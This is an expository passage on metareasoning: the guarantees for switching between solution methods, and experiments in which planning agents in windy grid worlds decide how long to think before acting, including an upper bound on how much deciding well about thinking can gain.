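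No other fixed switching time has a better guarantee. If she gave up after five hours, just before the clever method would have finished, she would take 15 hours instead of just over five. But the guarantee only covers the worst case, and she may do better on average if she knows more about how long the clever method takes. If it nearly always finishes within an hour or not at all, she should switch after an hour.

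For most problems there is no such guarantee, and researchers test approximations instead. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024), a paper on robot planning, notes that the value of computation is hard to calculate and that approximating it has become a research subject in itself. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues tested a myopic rule on agents crossing a windy grid. The rule assumes that another round of thinking will improve the plan by no more than the last round did. When the agent stayed in place while it thought, the rule did better than thinking for a fixed number of rounds at the start, even when that number was the best one for each setting. In another grid, where the wind blew the agent away from its goal while it thought, the rule gained little, and one to three rounds of thinking at the start were nearly optimal. Looking several rounds ahead made results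 worse in their experiments because prediction errors accumulated.

They also calculated an upper bound on how much an agent could gain by deciding well when to think. They divided the expected cost of following its initial plan without thinking by the expected cost of the best possible plan. In one grid these costs were 1,089 and 103.9, so good metareasoning could reduce the cost by a factor of at most 10.5. In another they were 119.4 and 66, a factor of at most 1.8. This bound holds for any way of dividing time between thinking and moving, but an agent can't use it to decide whether to think, because calculating it requires knowing the best plan.

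None of these guarantees covers all four uses of the saver's hour. They apply to working on known problems with known methods, and compare the result with the best someone could have done on those problems. A bound on what she loses by learning or checking too little would have to cover future decisions she can't yet describe.
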